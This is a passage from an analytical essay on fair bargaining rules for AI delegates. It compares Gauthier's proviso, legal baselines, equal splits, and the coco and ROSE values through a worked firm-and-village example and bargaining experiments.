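Buchanan's starting point already excludes the threat to foul the water, because the firm would lose 5 units by carrying it out and wouldn't do so if it were acting alone. It keeps the diversion, because the firm profits from that every year. Gauthier's starting point excludes both. With the threat already excluded, removing the diversion moves another 10 units to the village. The village gets the whole 10 back because the diversion had raised the firm's fallback and lowered the village's, widening the gap between them by 20.

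This corrects only the current deal. The village has also lost years of harvests, and a baseline set at what would happen from now on without the diversion doesn't compensate for that loss. The delegates could treat past damage as a debt. If the firm owed the village 15 units, the starting point would become (15, 35) and the deal would become 40 to 60.

A 40 to 60 split leaves the firm no better off than walking away, because its real fallback is still 40 whatever the delegates agree to count. If a wrong has moved w units from the village's fallback to the firm's, the corrected deal gives the firm 65 − w. The firm has a reason to sign only if this is more than 40, so w must be below 25, half of the real surplus. The two delegates can correct a wrong smaller than that by themselves, because the firm still gains from the project. Correcting a larger one takes a court, or some other power that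 can make the firm give the water back.

This is Buchanan's argument in numerical form. Suppose the diversion had moved 30 units, so that the village is entitled to a deal that gives the firm 35 and the village 65. The firm would refuse, but it might accept 41 for itself and 59 for the village. If the village's delegate insisted on the full entitlement, the village would get 10 instead of 59. But if the delegate accepted any deal the firm would sign, the firm would have a reason to take more next time. Gauthier's theory identifies the just deal, but the designer still has to decide how much of the principal's welfare the delegate may risk to get it.

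### Objections to the proviso

The argument from the story of the masters and slaves holds only if the masters have disarmed permanently. If they can easily bring the overseers back, the former slaves have a reason to keep working, and a bargain that began in coercion can last for generations. The story therefore shows only that such bargains are fragile when the threat disappears. A firm that can pollute the water as easily next year as this year keeps its threat, so it has little reason to expect its bargain to fail.

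Another objection is that the proviso permits too much. Suppose someone finds a stranger drowning and demands everything the stranger owns in exchange for a rescue. The stranger would have drowned if nobody had come, so the rescuer has made nothing worse, and under the proviso the stranger still has to bargain from the prospect of drowning. If the firm were the village's only employer, it could use the same reasoning to defend a threat to close its plant, since there would have been no plant without the firm. But the villagers may have given up farming and taken out mortgages because the plant was there, so it seems wrong to say that closing it merely returns them to where they started.

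Removing every wrong from the baseline still leaves the village with 45 and the firm with 55. The firm gets more because it has somewhere else to build, perhaps because it was lucky or had rich founders, and the proviso allows that. Hardin (2009) makes a related point in *Bargaining for Justice*, calling Gauthier's theory of distributive justice partial because it covers only the gains from joint endeavors and doesn't redistribute what people could have produced by themselves.

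Philosophers have also complained that Gauthier set out to derive morality from self-interest and then put a moral rule into the starting position. That may be a serious problem for Gauthier's project, but it matters much less here. A designer who wants a delegate to ignore extortion has to specify what counts as extortion, but doesn't have to prove that ignoring it is in everyone's interest.

### Which wrongs count, and who says so?

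A new shop profits by taking customers from the old one across the street. Almost nobody would call this coercion, although the old shop is worse off than if the new one had never opened. People do object when the new shop spreads lies about the old one's food. A delegate therefore needs a way to tell which harmful acts count as wrongs, and it matters who decides. Principals who wrote their own lists of wrongs would mostly include things other people had done to them. If a developer wrote one list for all its delegates, a private company would be deciding what millions of people may bring to a negotiation.

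Threats made during the talks are the easiest wrongs to handle, because both delegates can see the threat and compare the fallbacks before and after it. Older wrongs are harder to handle the further back they go. If the firm diverted the stream last year, the village can point to last year's harvest. If the diversion happened sixty years ago, the delegates would have to work out what the village would be like today if it had kept its water. It might have irrigated more land, sold the water to the firm anyway, or lost the stream in a drought. The village's ancestors may also have taken the land from someone else, whose descendants have no delegate in the talks.

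Rawls later gave a reason not to trace this history at all. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that Rawls came to measure mutual advantage from an equal division because people's holdings in an unjust society already reflect bargaining power left over from earlier injustices. Fisher and McClennen (2011), in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited*, defend a bargain of this kind, in which people start out equal and accept only the most equal of the efficient improvements, regardless of who could threaten whom. Delegates who start from equality don't have to argue about the stream, but they also ignore claims that many people would consider legitimate, such as a claim to land that someone bought honestly.

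If the delegates do look at the past, they will often disagree about what happened. Suppose the firm's delegate says the diversion was lawful and asks for 65 units, while the village's delegate says it was theft and asks for 45. Together they ask for 110 units from a project worth 100, so if both insist on their entitlements, there is no deal, even though each has followed the same rule.

Human negotiators would probably make such disputes worse. Mullen and Bauman, in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, cite research on egocentrism in negotiations and on the limits of people's ability to simulate a negotiation in their heads. An AI delegate might simulate negotiations better, but a loyal one would have a strong incentive to bias the simulation in its own side's favor. Under the earlier rules, a party gained half a unit for every unit by which it exaggerated its no-deal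 payoff. Under an entitlement baseline, a party that uses an invented grievance to convince the other side that it is owed one unit raises its own starting point by one and lowers the other's by one, so it gains a full unit, twice as much as before.

One remedy is to average the two starting points, weighted by the chance that the diversion was a wrong. If both delegates put that chance at 60 percent, they start from (34, 16) and agree on 59 to 41. Lawyers settle cases in much the same way, by asking what a court would probably decide. This remedy works only if the delegates have similar estimates, which is more likely if an outside body would really hear the dispute and the delegates can study its past decisions.

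The fair baseline then applies only to people who can afford to prove that they deserve it. On those odds, the village's claim is worth 6 units. If a lawsuit would cost the village 8, the firm's delegate knows that the village won't sue and can ignore the claim.

### Starting from the law

Krier offers a practical answer to the same problem for AI agents. Before agents can bargain over noise, someone has to decide whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Luke and Matthew lacked such a decision. Krier thinks the agents can't make it themselves, because it is a collective choice about values. In Krier's view, the best place to start is the rights that centuries of court decisions have established, and democratic politics should change those rights where they need to change.

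For a designer, using the law has clear advantages over using a list of wrongs drawn up by philosophers. Both delegates can look up the law, and courts exist to settle disputes about it. Limitation periods set how far back a claimant may go. If the law gives the village a right to the stream, the delegates start from (30, 20), and the firm's delegate can't easily deny that the law provides an answer, though it may dislike it. If the law gives the water to whoever can divert it, they start from (40, 10).

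Krier also partly answers the problem of cost. Legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies in computing, and governments or charities could provide basic agents for people who can't pay, much as governments provide public defenders now. The village could then afford to press a claim worth 6 units. Court time and expert evidence would still cost money, so the smallest claims might cost more to press than they are worth.

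The proposal is weakest where the law is unjust. Slavery was legal in many places for centuries, and a delegate that took the law as its baseline would have counted slaves among the master's assets and worked out what the master should receive for giving them up. Britain's Parliament reasoned this way in 1833, when it abolished slavery in most of the empire and granted £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Gauthier's proviso would have ruled out the owners' claim, because they had gained by making other people worse off.

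Krier relies on democracy to correct bad laws, but describes existing political systems as slow and captured by special interests. Krier hopes that agents will help by representing citizens continuously and making corruption easier to detect, but also acknowledges a problem attributed to the economist Daron Acemoglu. People who hold political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later, because no one above them can enforce the promise. Legal baselines would make this problem more pressing in one respect. If a change in water law shifts the starting point by 10 units in every bargain between a firm and a village, firms will pay a lot to get it. Some of the effort that would have gone into threats would go into lobbying instead.

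A just allocation of rights doesn't guarantee good terms for the people who hold them. In one of Krier's examples, a poor farmer sells a rich factory the right to pollute for very little, because the farmer needs cash now and can't wait for a better offer. The law gave the farmer a good starting point, but the gap in wealth still affects the price.

In other cases, such as the threat to close the only local plant, the law provides little or no guidance. Some countries also forbid the strikes and boycotts that weaker parties could use in response. Democratic choice also represents only those who can vote. If a factory is upstream of a village in another country, the villagers have no say in the law that governs the factory.

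Delegates for states would have the least settled baseline of all. In disputes over shared rivers, upstream states have sometimes claimed all the water that rises on their territory, while downstream states have claimed the flow they have always had. The two claims give the talks different starting points, and an international court can usually choose between them only if both states have agreed to let it.

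## Can a delegate start from an equal split?

Delegates could avoid arguing about old wrongs by treating the two sides as equals, but "an equal split" can mean two rules. If the firm and the village split the surplus equally, they get 65 and 35, as under Nash's formula, and fallbacks and threats matter as much as before. If they split the whole equally, each gets 50, and fallbacks have no influence as long as both sides still prefer the deal to walking away.

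### What "Split the Pie" splits

Nalebuff (2023), in *Split the Pie*, aims to help people negotiate "in a fair and principled way", including people who think they have little power. The pie that Nalebuff would split equally is only the value that the deal adds to what the parties could get by themselves, as strategy+business' *A kinder, gentler deal* explains. In Nalebuff's example, a pizzeria will give Alice and Bob 12 slices of pizza if they can agree how to divide them. If they can't, Alice gets four slices and Bob gets two. Agreement adds six slices, so each gets three more, and Alice ends up with seven and Bob with five, instead of the six each they would get from an equal split of all 12.

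Nalebuff argues that neither side can create the added value without the other, so both have an equal claim to it, even if one is much richer or less eager. This is a good reply to a firm that wants to divide the 100 units 80 to 20, in proportion to the fallbacks. Splitting the added value equally raises the village's share from 20 to 35, but still takes the fallbacks as given.

If the firm threatens to foul the water, the deal adds 95 units to the no-deal payoffs, and splitting those equally gives 82.5 to 17.5 again. But Nalebuff's reason for an equal split doesn't support that result, because the firm could produce 45 of the 95 units by itself by leaving the water alone. Only the other 50 require both sides, so a delegate that followed Nalebuff's reason would split only those equally and return to 65 to 35.

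### When one side would walk away

A delegate that always insisted on an equal split of the whole would lose some deals. Suppose the firm's other site were worth 60 instead of 40. The project would still add 30 units, but the firm would reject an offer of 50. The usual fix, which economists call "deal-me-out", gives the firm 60 and the village 40. This rule divides the whole equally unless one side would do better by leaving, in which case that side gets just enough to stay.

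| Fallbacks (firm, village) | Equal split of the surplus | Equal split of the whole, with the walk-away limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 10 | 45 to 55 | 50 to 50 |
| 40, 10 | 65 to 35 | 50 to 50 |
| 60, 10 | 75 to 25 | 60 to 40 |
| 80, 10 | 85 to 15 | 80 to 20 |
| 35, −30 (threat to foul the water) | 82.5 to 17.5 | 50 to 50 |

Under the walk-away limit, a fallback affects the split only when it is worth more than half of the whole. The threat to foul the water therefore gains the firm nothing. A threat can still work against a party with a strong fallback. If the village could make 60 without the firm, and the firm had a weak fallback, the village would get 60 from the deal. The firm could reduce that to 50 by threatening to cut the village's fallback to 20.

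The limit also changes what a delegate gains by exaggerating. Each unit that a firm adds to its apparent fallback now gets the firm nothing up to 50 and a full unit after that, instead of half a unit throughout. A firm with a real fallback of 60 therefore has a strong incentive to call it 70. If it tells the truth, it gains nothing from the deal, because the village gets the entire surplus of 30. A designer would probably want to offer such a firm slightly more than 60, so that it has a reason to accept.

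Two purely selfish bargainers could arrive at this rule if refusing an offer costs them only time. Suppose the talks never collapse by accident, as they could in van Damme's account of the Nash solution, but each refusal shrinks everything on offer to a fraction δ of its former value. If the side making the offer keeps a share x, the other accepts only if 1 − x is at least δx, which is what it could get by refusing and making the next offer. The first offer therefore gives the proposer

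x = 1 / (1 + δ)

or about 50.3 percent if each refusal costs 1 percent. A firm that expects about 50 from further talks has no reason to leave for 40, so the village can ignore a warning that it will. It can't ignore a fallback of 60.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argued on these grounds that economists had been naive to treat outside options, the payoffs a bargainer can get by leaving the talks, as disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula. Which treatment fits an AI delegate depends on its situation. If a planning authority will cancel the project unless the two sides agree by Friday, what each side gets if the talks fail matters a great deal. If they can keep talking as long as they like and lose only through delay, a fallback worth less to a side than the deal it would otherwise get should matter little.

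### Measuring from a reference outcome or toward a claim

Between ignoring fallbacks and splitting the surplus, there are rules that let fallbacks count for something but reduce their weight. Gupta and Livne (1988), in *Resolving a Conflict Situation with a Reference Outcome*, start from an outcome that both sides already accept as a minimum, such as last year's contract. It must be better for both than no deal, and it must leave room for improvement. Their solution is a variation of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If the reference outcome is (r₁, r₂) and the parties' best cases are a₁ and a₂, it is the efficient agreement for which

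(x − r₁) / (a₁ − r₁) = (y − r₂) / (a₂ − r₂)

The fallbacks still affect the best cases, because neither side can be pushed below its fallback.

Suppose an old contract gave the firm and the village 45 each, and the project has since become worth 100. The best cases are 90 for the firm and 60 for the village, or 45 and 15 above the old contract. With 10 new units to divide, each side gets a sixth of its possible improvement, so the deal is 52.5 to 47.5. If the firm threatens to pollute the water, the best cases become 130 and 65, and the deal moves only to about 53.1 to 46.9. The threat gains the firm 0.6 units instead of 17.5, because the two sides are bargaining over only 10. Two delegates without an earlier contract would first have to agree on a reference outcome, and the firm's delegate has no obvious reason to accept an equal split.

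Chun and Thomson (1992), in *Bargaining problems with claims*, added a different kind of point to Nash's problem. Each party has a claim, and the claims together exceed what is available, as when a bankrupt company owes its creditors more than it has. Karos points out that claims and disagreement points aren't the same thing, because a party may accept a deal that falls short of its claim. Chun and Thomson's proportional solution still measures gains from the disagreement point, but gives each party the same fraction of the gain it claims:

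(x − d₁) / (c₁ − d₁) = (y − d₂) / (c₂ − d₂)

where c₁ and c₂ are the claims. Suppose the firm and the village each claim all 100 units. From (40, 10), the firm is 60 short of its claim and the village 90 short. The surplus of 50 covers a third of each shortfall, so the deal is 60 to 40. Under the threat, the shortfalls become 65 and 130, and the deal is about 66.7 to 33.3. Equal claims thus weaken the threat, which now gains the firm 6.7 units, but don't eliminate it.

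This rule needs a limit on what a party may claim. If the firm claimed 150 instead of 100, it would get 67.5 without threatening anyone. Requiring claims to come from a contract or a court would make them harder to inflate, but the delegates would again have to argue about entitlements.

### Which rule do people follow?

Economists have tested these rules on people, mostly students bargaining over small sums. Binmore and colleagues tested the prediction that an outside option matters only when it binds, and reported that it did well against the conventional prediction. In *Reference points in sequential bargaining* (2024), Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues repeated the test with more extreme options, as part of a study of 264 students in Oslo. The two students in each pair took turns proposing how to divide 80 units, and both the total and the options shrank by 10 percent after each refusal.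 Only the person responding to an offer could leave. That person then took an option initially worth 20 or 60, and the proposer got nothing.

If people treated the option as a disagreement payoff and split the surplus evenly, responders would get 62.5 percent of the total with an option of 20 and 87.5 percent with an option of 60. Responders averaged 42 to 52 percent with the smaller option and 70 to 75 percent with the larger one, which is itself worth 75 percent of the total. These averages include games in which the responder left, but the results were similar without them. The results did not differ significantly between people who had earned their options in a coding task and people who had received them at random.

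The selfish theory predicted other results less well. When a proposer with an option of 60 faced a responder with an option of 20, the proposer could have held the responder to about 25 percent by threatening to leave in the next round. But responders in that position averaged 52 percent when options were random and 42 percent when they were earned. Responders also left far more often than they should have, in 26 percent of games with random options and 41 percent with earned ones. When someone left with 60, nobody received the other 20 units.

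People seem to pay more attention to payoffs that both sides receive automatically if the talks fail. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) varied these payoffs at random between 5 and 45 percent of the total, so both sides always did better with half than with no deal. When a participant's fallback payoff rose by one unit, they got about 0.2 units more from the deal if each side made a single demand, and about 0.3 more if the sides could exchange offers. Splitting the surplus equally would have given them 0.5 more. The walk-away limit predicts no effect, so neither rule describes what the participants did.

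Anbarci and Feltovich's *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (2017) also tested fallbacks worth more than half of the money being divided. At the University of Aberdeen, 176 people earned their fallbacks by turning letters into numbers, at 15 pence a word, and then bargained over £10. In about a quarter of the pairs, one person had earned more than £5. In the other pairs, equal splits made up 54 percent of agreements when each person made a single demand and 42 percent when they exchanged offers. In pairs where one person had earned more than £5, those shares fell to 5 and 8 percent.

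The table shows how strongly agreements responded to fallbacks. Each figure is the effect of a person's own fallback plus the size of the effect of the other person's.

| | Neither fallback above half | One fallback above half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted if people split the surplus | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted by the walk-away limit | 0 | 1 |
| Observed with single demands | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Observed with offers back and forth | 0.68 | 0.87 |

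Anbarci and Feltovich conclude that people who had a dominant fallback and could exchange offers exploited their position almost fully. That is true if full exploitation means responding to fallbacks as much as theory predicts. But the combined effect would also be 1 under the walk-away limit, so we can't tell from the figure of 0.87 whether the stronger side took half of the surplus or just enough to stay.

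Some people accept equality even when it costs them money. Anbarci and Feltovich recall a 1982 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer in which people who could have had about 80 percent of the total without a deal often accepted half. They bargained face to face and signed the agreement together, so embarrassment may explain their generosity. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, found something similar among 210 anonymous participants in Paris and Tokyo. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned real money. In one of the 12 versions, one person's hens laid twice as many eggs, and without a deal that person would get 180 units of money and the other 30. The most common deal gave them 100 each. Just over half of the deals in that version gave the stronger person less than 180.

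The sacrifice was small in absolute terms, since 80 units were worth 80 euro cents in Paris. Equal splits became rare when they would have cost the stronger person at least 62 percent of the fallback. Across the 12 versions, an equal split of the money was the most common agreement. Deal-me-out came closest to the agreements on average, while the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions matched them badly.

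Such results make an equal split a plausible default for delegates that serve ordinary people, who would at least recognize it. The results are weaker evidence of what delegates would do if nobody built the rule in. People may settle for half partly because asking for more is awkward or because working out their leverage is hard, and a capable AI delegate might have neither problem. A person who gives up 80 cents to be fair might also be unhappy with a delegate that gave up a fifth of the price of a house.

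### Is half a good default?

An equal split of the whole requires less information than the other rules. Delegates need to know only the total, unless one side says it would rather leave, whereas splitting the surplus requires knowing both fallbacks as well. A principal can also check the result without understanding bargaining theory.

An equal split is also a natural focal point, a solution that people expect each other to choose because it stands out. Focal points help most when the parties can't talk, which may explain why equal splits were more common in Aberdeen among people who made a single demand than among those who exchanged offers. Delegates that can exchange thousands of offers in a minute need a focal point less, although one could still save them from a long dispute over which fairness rule to use.

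Splitting the whole equally is simple only if the delegates agree on what the whole includes. Suppose the firm also owns a warehouse that earns 20 units whether or not it builds on the village's land. If the delegates count the warehouse, the whole is 120 and each side gets 60, so the village gains 10 units only because the accounts changed. Splitting the surplus avoids this problem because the warehouse adds 20 to both the total and the firm's fallback. The surplus stays at 50, and the village still gets 35. This is a strong argument for Nalebuff's version, because delegates that split the whole would need a separate rule for what to include, and each would argue for the rule that suited its principal.

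Navarro and Veszteg's participants also had to choose whether to split the hens or the money equally. When one person's hens laid two eggs and the other's laid one, taking 75 hens each would have given the first person twice as much money. When both had a fallback of 30 hens, the most common deal gave the first person 50 hens and the second 100, which equalized the money. This was easy because an on-screen simulator showed what each would earn. A delegate can't count on the two sides agreeing what to equalize when one cares about money and the other about keeping its land.

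An equal split also ignores what each side put in. Suppose the firm spends 30 units on a survey that raises the project's value from 60 to 100. If the delegates split the whole value equally, the firm's share rises by only 20, so it would do better not to pay for the survey. Splitting the surplus has the same problem if the money is already spent when the talks begin. The delegates could reimburse the firm first and split the remaining 70, but then they have to decide which costs to reimburse.

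People do give some weight to contributions, but not consistently. In the other part of the Oslo study, each person contributed 20 or 60 units to the total, and the contributions were worth nothing outside the deal. Responders who had put in 20 against the proposer's 60 averaged 41 percent when contributions were random and 34 percent when they were earned, a difference that could be due to chance. A division in proportion to contributions would have given them 25 percent. Responders who had put in 60 against the proposer's 20 got only 45 to 48 percent, although a proportional division would have given them 75 percent. Brekke and colleagues suggest that proposers may have followed whichever idea of fairness favored them, and loyal delegates would have good reason to do the same.

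An equal split also doesn't account for need or for how many people each delegate represents. The village might need the money for a clinic and the firm might barely notice it, yet each would get 50. If the village has 500 residents and the firm has 5 owners, that means 0.1 units per resident and 10 per owner. Splitting equally per person instead would give the firm about 1 unit, which it would refuse, so under the walk-away limit the firm would get 40 and the village 60.

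If the rule counts delegates instead of people, a party can gain by sending more delegates. Suppose the village sends two, one for each side of the river, and the rule divides the 100 units equally among all the delegates. A third of the total is less than the firm's fallback of 40, so the firm gets 40 and the two halves of the village get 30 each. The village has gained 10 units by sending a second delegate, and the firm could respond by sending one for each of its subsidiaries.

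## Can a bargaining rule ignore threats but respect real alternatives?

An equal split of the whole gives the firm no credit for its other site, even though that site is a real alternative, and an entitlement baseline requires someone to decide which acts are wrongs. A simpler rule would need only a list of what each side could do and what would result, and still wouldn't reward the power to hurt the other side.

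### The coco value

Nash's formula requires a disagreement point, while the coco (cooperative-competitive) value is calculated from the list of options. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, explain the coco value with two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second $1, and they share the customers if they choose the same place. If they act independently, both go to the beach and make $300 and $100. They would make the most together, $680, with the first vendor at the beach and the second at the airport.

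The coco value starts by giving each vendor half of that, $340. It then adjusts for strength using a hypothetical contest in which each vendor tries to maximize its own profit minus the other's. Both would go to the beach, where the first vendor would earn $200 more than the second, so half of that difference, $100, moves from the second vendor to the first. The first ends up with $440 and the second with $240. The arithmetic is the same as Shapley's, with the contest determining the size of the gap.

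Nobody in this example wants to hurt anyone, but suppose Alice acquires a machine that could harm Bob at no cost to her, and Bob would pay $1,000 to avoid the harm. In the imaginary contest she uses the machine and gets $1,000 ahead, so Bob has to pay her $500. As in Nash's model, Alice would gain less if carrying out the threat cost her anything. Kalai and Kalai point out that a popular alternative ignores such costs because it measures each side's strength by what that side can guarantee itself. The firm can guarantee itself 40 and the village only −30, so that rule would give the firm 85 even if fouling the water would bankrupt the firm.

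### The condition that lets threats in

Kalai and Kalai prove that the coco value is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions. The condition responsible for Alice's $500 is monotonicity in actions, which requires that removing one of a party's options never makes that party better off.

To see how this leads to the $500, suppose first that the machine is already running and Alice can't stop it. Bob has a switch that would stop it and transfer $500 from him to her. Alice ends up $1,000 ahead of him whether or not he uses the switch, and another of the conditions then requires the rule to leave her at least that far ahead. The best total is zero, so she gets at least $500. If Alice can also turn the machine off, she still gets at least $500 by monotonicity. Finally, taking away Bob's switch can't make him better off, so she still gets at least $500.

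Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer who criticized the coco value on the Alignment Forum, rejects the step that gives Alice the off switch. Bob might pay to escape a machine that nobody could have prevented from running, but it doesn't follow that he should pay someone who could leave it off.

Kalai and Kalai have a good reason for wanting the condition, though. Suppose two neighbours share a lawn. If exactly one of them waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. Otherwise both get 0. Under the coco value, one neighbour waters the lawn and receives 2 from the other, so each ends up with 3. If one neighbour's sprinkler breaks, the other would still rather water the lawn and get 1 than leave it unwatered and get 0, so a rule that followed self-interest would give 5 to the neighbour with the broken sprinkler. Each would then want to break their own sprinkler first. Under the coco value,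 both still get 3. Kalai and Kalai also think it natural for an arbiter to reward people for revealing more options, because this helps the arbiter find the highest total payoff.

### Falling back on self-interest

Diffractor's first repair keeps the equal division of the surplus but changes the fallback. Under the new fallback, if the talks fail, each side does what is best for itself, given what the other is doing, rather than what would hurt the other most. For the firm and the village, this gives the same starting point as Buchanan's theory and a deal of 65 to 35.

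The change can matter even more than it does for the village. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a study of how agents that can't communicate might still settle on terms, describes a game in which each player gets 3 if both look after themselves. The second player can also take an action that lowers its own payoff by 1 and the first player's by 6. When the second player uses this as a threat in Nash's model, the agreed outcome gives the second player 4.75 and the first 2.5, which is less than the first would have got if nobody had negotiated.

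Self-interest often allows more than one fallback. When both sprinklers work, it is in your interest to water if your neighbour won't, and not to water if your neighbour will. That gives one fallback with payoffs of 1 and 5 and another with 5 and 1. Both produce the best total of 6, so there is no surplus to divide, and the parties can only disagree about which fallback to use. Diffractor prefers to let them use a shared random signal, such as a coin toss that assigns each of them an action, as long as neither would want to deviate from it. This makes acceptable fallbacks easier to compute but adds more of them, and Diffractor found no principled way to choose among them.

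A small change in payoffs can also change the fallback a lot. Suppose fouling the water would save the firm 0.01 units instead of costing it 5. A self-interested firm would then foul it, the fallbacks would become 40.01 and −30, and the firm's share would rise from 65 to 85. A firm that expected this would look for a production process in which polluting was slightly cheaper than not polluting.

With three parties, a further difficulty is that two can ally and leave out the third. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives an example in which the players get 5, 5 and 15 if each acts alone. If the first two cooperate with each other, they get 8 each and the third gets 5. No agreement that gives everyone at least their original payoff can give either of the first two as much as 8, so they would reject it and cooperate with each other. The paper suggests a fallback that assumes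 the other players might form such alliances but would not act purely to do harm. This lowers the third player's fallback from 15 to 5.

### The ROSE value

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* recommends looking at Diffractor's second attempt, the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. The value is easiest to understand when only one side can act.

Suppose Bob chooses what to do and Alice can only pay him. Bob's best option for himself gives him $41 and Alice nothing. Another option gives him $30 and Alice $60. The coco value would give Bob $65.50 of the $90 total, and $115.50 if he also had a free way to inflict $100 of harm on Alice. Under the ROSE value, Alice offers Bob just enough to bring his total to $41.01, leaving her with $48.99, and he accepts because he can't do better alone. Being able to harm Alice makes no difference, because it doesn't raise what Bob can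 get for himself.

Diffractor proved that in this one-sided case no other outcome meets five conditions:

- Each party gets at least what it can guarantee alone.
- The parties achieve the largest possible total.
- Adding a duplicate of an existing option changes nothing.
- Extra options never hurt Bob.
- Giving Bob a free way to destroy money changes nothing.

Ignoring the extra cent, the proof goes roughly like this. It starts with a version in which Bob has only two options: a button that gives him $41 and Alice $49, and the action that gives them $30 and $60. Alice is sure of at least $49 and Bob can guarantee himself $41. Those amounts add up to the whole $90, so they must be the outcome. Next, Bob gains the ability to destroy money for free, which by the last condition changes nothing. His favourite action, worth $41 to him and nothing to Alice, is now equivalent to pressing the button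 and destroying her $49, so adding it changes nothing. Finally, Bob loses the button and the ability to destroy money. Losing options can't help him, so he gets at most $41. He can still guarantee that much by taking his favourite action, so he gets exactly $41 and Alice gets the other $49.

### When both sides can act

If both sides have choices to make, it matters who commits first. Suppose party 1 commits to an action a, and party 2 then chooses b. Party 1 can pay party 2 to choose the b with the best total, and has to leave party 2 only what it could have got by suiting itself. The most party 1 can extract in this way is

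E₁ = maxₐ [ max_b (u₁ + u₂) − max_b u₂ ]

where u₁ and u₂ are the two payoffs. Party 2 then makes a counteroffer. If the two of them choose both actions together, they can reach the best total of all, M. Party 2 offers party 1 a cent more than E₁ to do that, and keeps the rest. E₂ is the same quantity with the roles reversed. Neither party has a better claim to go first, so the ROSE value averages the two orders:

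party 1 gets (M + E₁ − E₂) / 2

Diffractor's full version also allows the parties to randomize their actions.

For the firm and the village, M is 100. The project needs both signatures, so we assume that each side alone can commit only to what it will do if the project doesn't go ahead.

| Firm commits to | Total without the project | Village's best payoff | Firm can extract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
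| Building elsewhere | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Building elsewhere and fouling the water | 5 | −30 | 35 |

If the firm fouls the water, it can leave the village 40 less, but the total falls by 45. The firm therefore extracts more from its ordinary fallback than from fouling the water. If the village commits first, it can extract 10, because the total is 50 and the firm can get 40 for itself. The firm's share is (100 + 40 − 10)/2 = 65, with or without the threat.

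The rule also gives sensible results when the firm would profit from polluting. In this table, the first column shows what the firm would gain by polluting the water if there were no deal, and the other columns show its share of the 100.

| Firm's gain from fouling the water | Coco value | Self-interested fallback | ROSE value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5 | 82.5 | 65 | 65 |
| 0.01 | 85 | 85 | 65.01 |
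| 20 | 95 | 95 | 85 |

Under the ROSE value, the village compensates the firm only for the profit it gives up by keeping the water clean. Many people would say the village shouldn't have to pay even that, and Gauthier's proviso would imply the same. The ROSE value gives no weight to the harm itself, but it counts every profit as a real alternative, including profit from doing harm.

Diffractor's main theorem generalizes the first row. If every party gets buttons that destroy other parties' payoffs, up to any fixed limit, without reducing its own, and can press them alongside any other action, everyone's ROSE value stays the same. This holds for any number of parties, however unequal their buttons are. Small changes in payoffs also cause only small changes in the outcome, which rules out the jump from 65 to 85.

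For more than two parties, the rule averages over every order in which they could commit. Diffractor first tried a simpler extension that treated coalitions as single players, but it failed in a case where housemates share their home with a bomb. The bomb counts as a player and will explode unless someone puts a dollar in it. It would have exploded under the simpler rule, which gave it less than it could get by exploding.

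### Does the disagreement point still matter?

Diffractor also applied the rule to ordinary bargaining problems, where the two sides either agree on terms or take fixed no-deal payoffs. Let X be the most party 1 could get without pushing party 2 below its no-deal payoff, and let Y be the same for party 2. A ROSE point is an efficient agreement (x, y) for which

a(X − x) = b(Y − y)

The weights a and b put the two utilities on a common scale, using the rate at which the parties could trade one for the other near that agreement. On that scale, each side gives up the same amount from its best case. The no-deal payoffs affect the result only through X and Y, and Diffractor concludes that the disagreement point mostly doesn't matter unless it limits what someone can demand.

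In some cases this is right. Take the pie from earlier, where the first party's utility is its share and the second party's utility, s, is the square root of its share. Near any agreement, one more unit of s costs the first party 2s units, so the condition is

1 − x = 2s(1 − s)

Because 1 − x is s², this gives s = 2/3, and the first party gets 5/9 of the pie, or about 0.556. The threat to cut the second party's no-deal utility to −0.5 raised the first party's share under all three earlier formulas, but it has no effect here because each side's best case is the whole pie with or without the threat.

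The example of the firm and the village shows when the claim fails. Without the threat, the firm's best case is 90 and the village's is 60. Each gives up 25, and they agree on 65 to 35. If the threat moves the disagreement point to (35, −30), the best cases become 130 and 65. Each side gives up 47.5, and they agree on 82.5 to 17.5, as in Nash's model. With free transfers, a party can demand everything except the other side's no-deal payoff, so the disagreement point always limits demands. If the village had no money to pay with, the firm's best case under the threat would be only 100, and the split would be 67.5 to 32.5. The village would do better than the 26.4 it got under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but the firm would still gain 2.5 from the threat.

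A bargaining problem can also have several ROSE points. Suppose again that two parties can have 0.75 each, or let one have 1 and the other 0, or hold a lottery over these options, and that both get nothing without a deal. The problem is symmetric and (0.75, 0.75) is a ROSE point, but so are approximately (0.83, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.83). Diffractor suggests that the parties bargain again over which point to choose, starting from the worst that each could get at any of them. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the unequal points move closer together, to about (0.78, 0.67) and (0.67, 0.78), and further rounds bring them closer still. This works if both sides agree to treat (0.5, 0.5) as the new fallback, but the party that would get 0.83 has some reason to refuse.

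### Conditional threats

In one calculation, the firm's threat gained it nothing because it committed to fouling the water outright, which reduced both the village's fallback and the total the firm could extract from. In the other, the firm fouls the water only if the village refuses to sign. That worsens the village's alternative but keeps the project's full 100 available, so the threat gains the firm the full 17.5.

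The firm can do better still if it makes this conditional threat when it moves first and if, when the village moves first, the village assumes the firm will act in its own interest. The firm then gets 130 when it moves first and 40 when the village does, an average of 85. This is more than the 82.5 it gets from the coco value, because the cost of carrying out the threat no longer counts against it.

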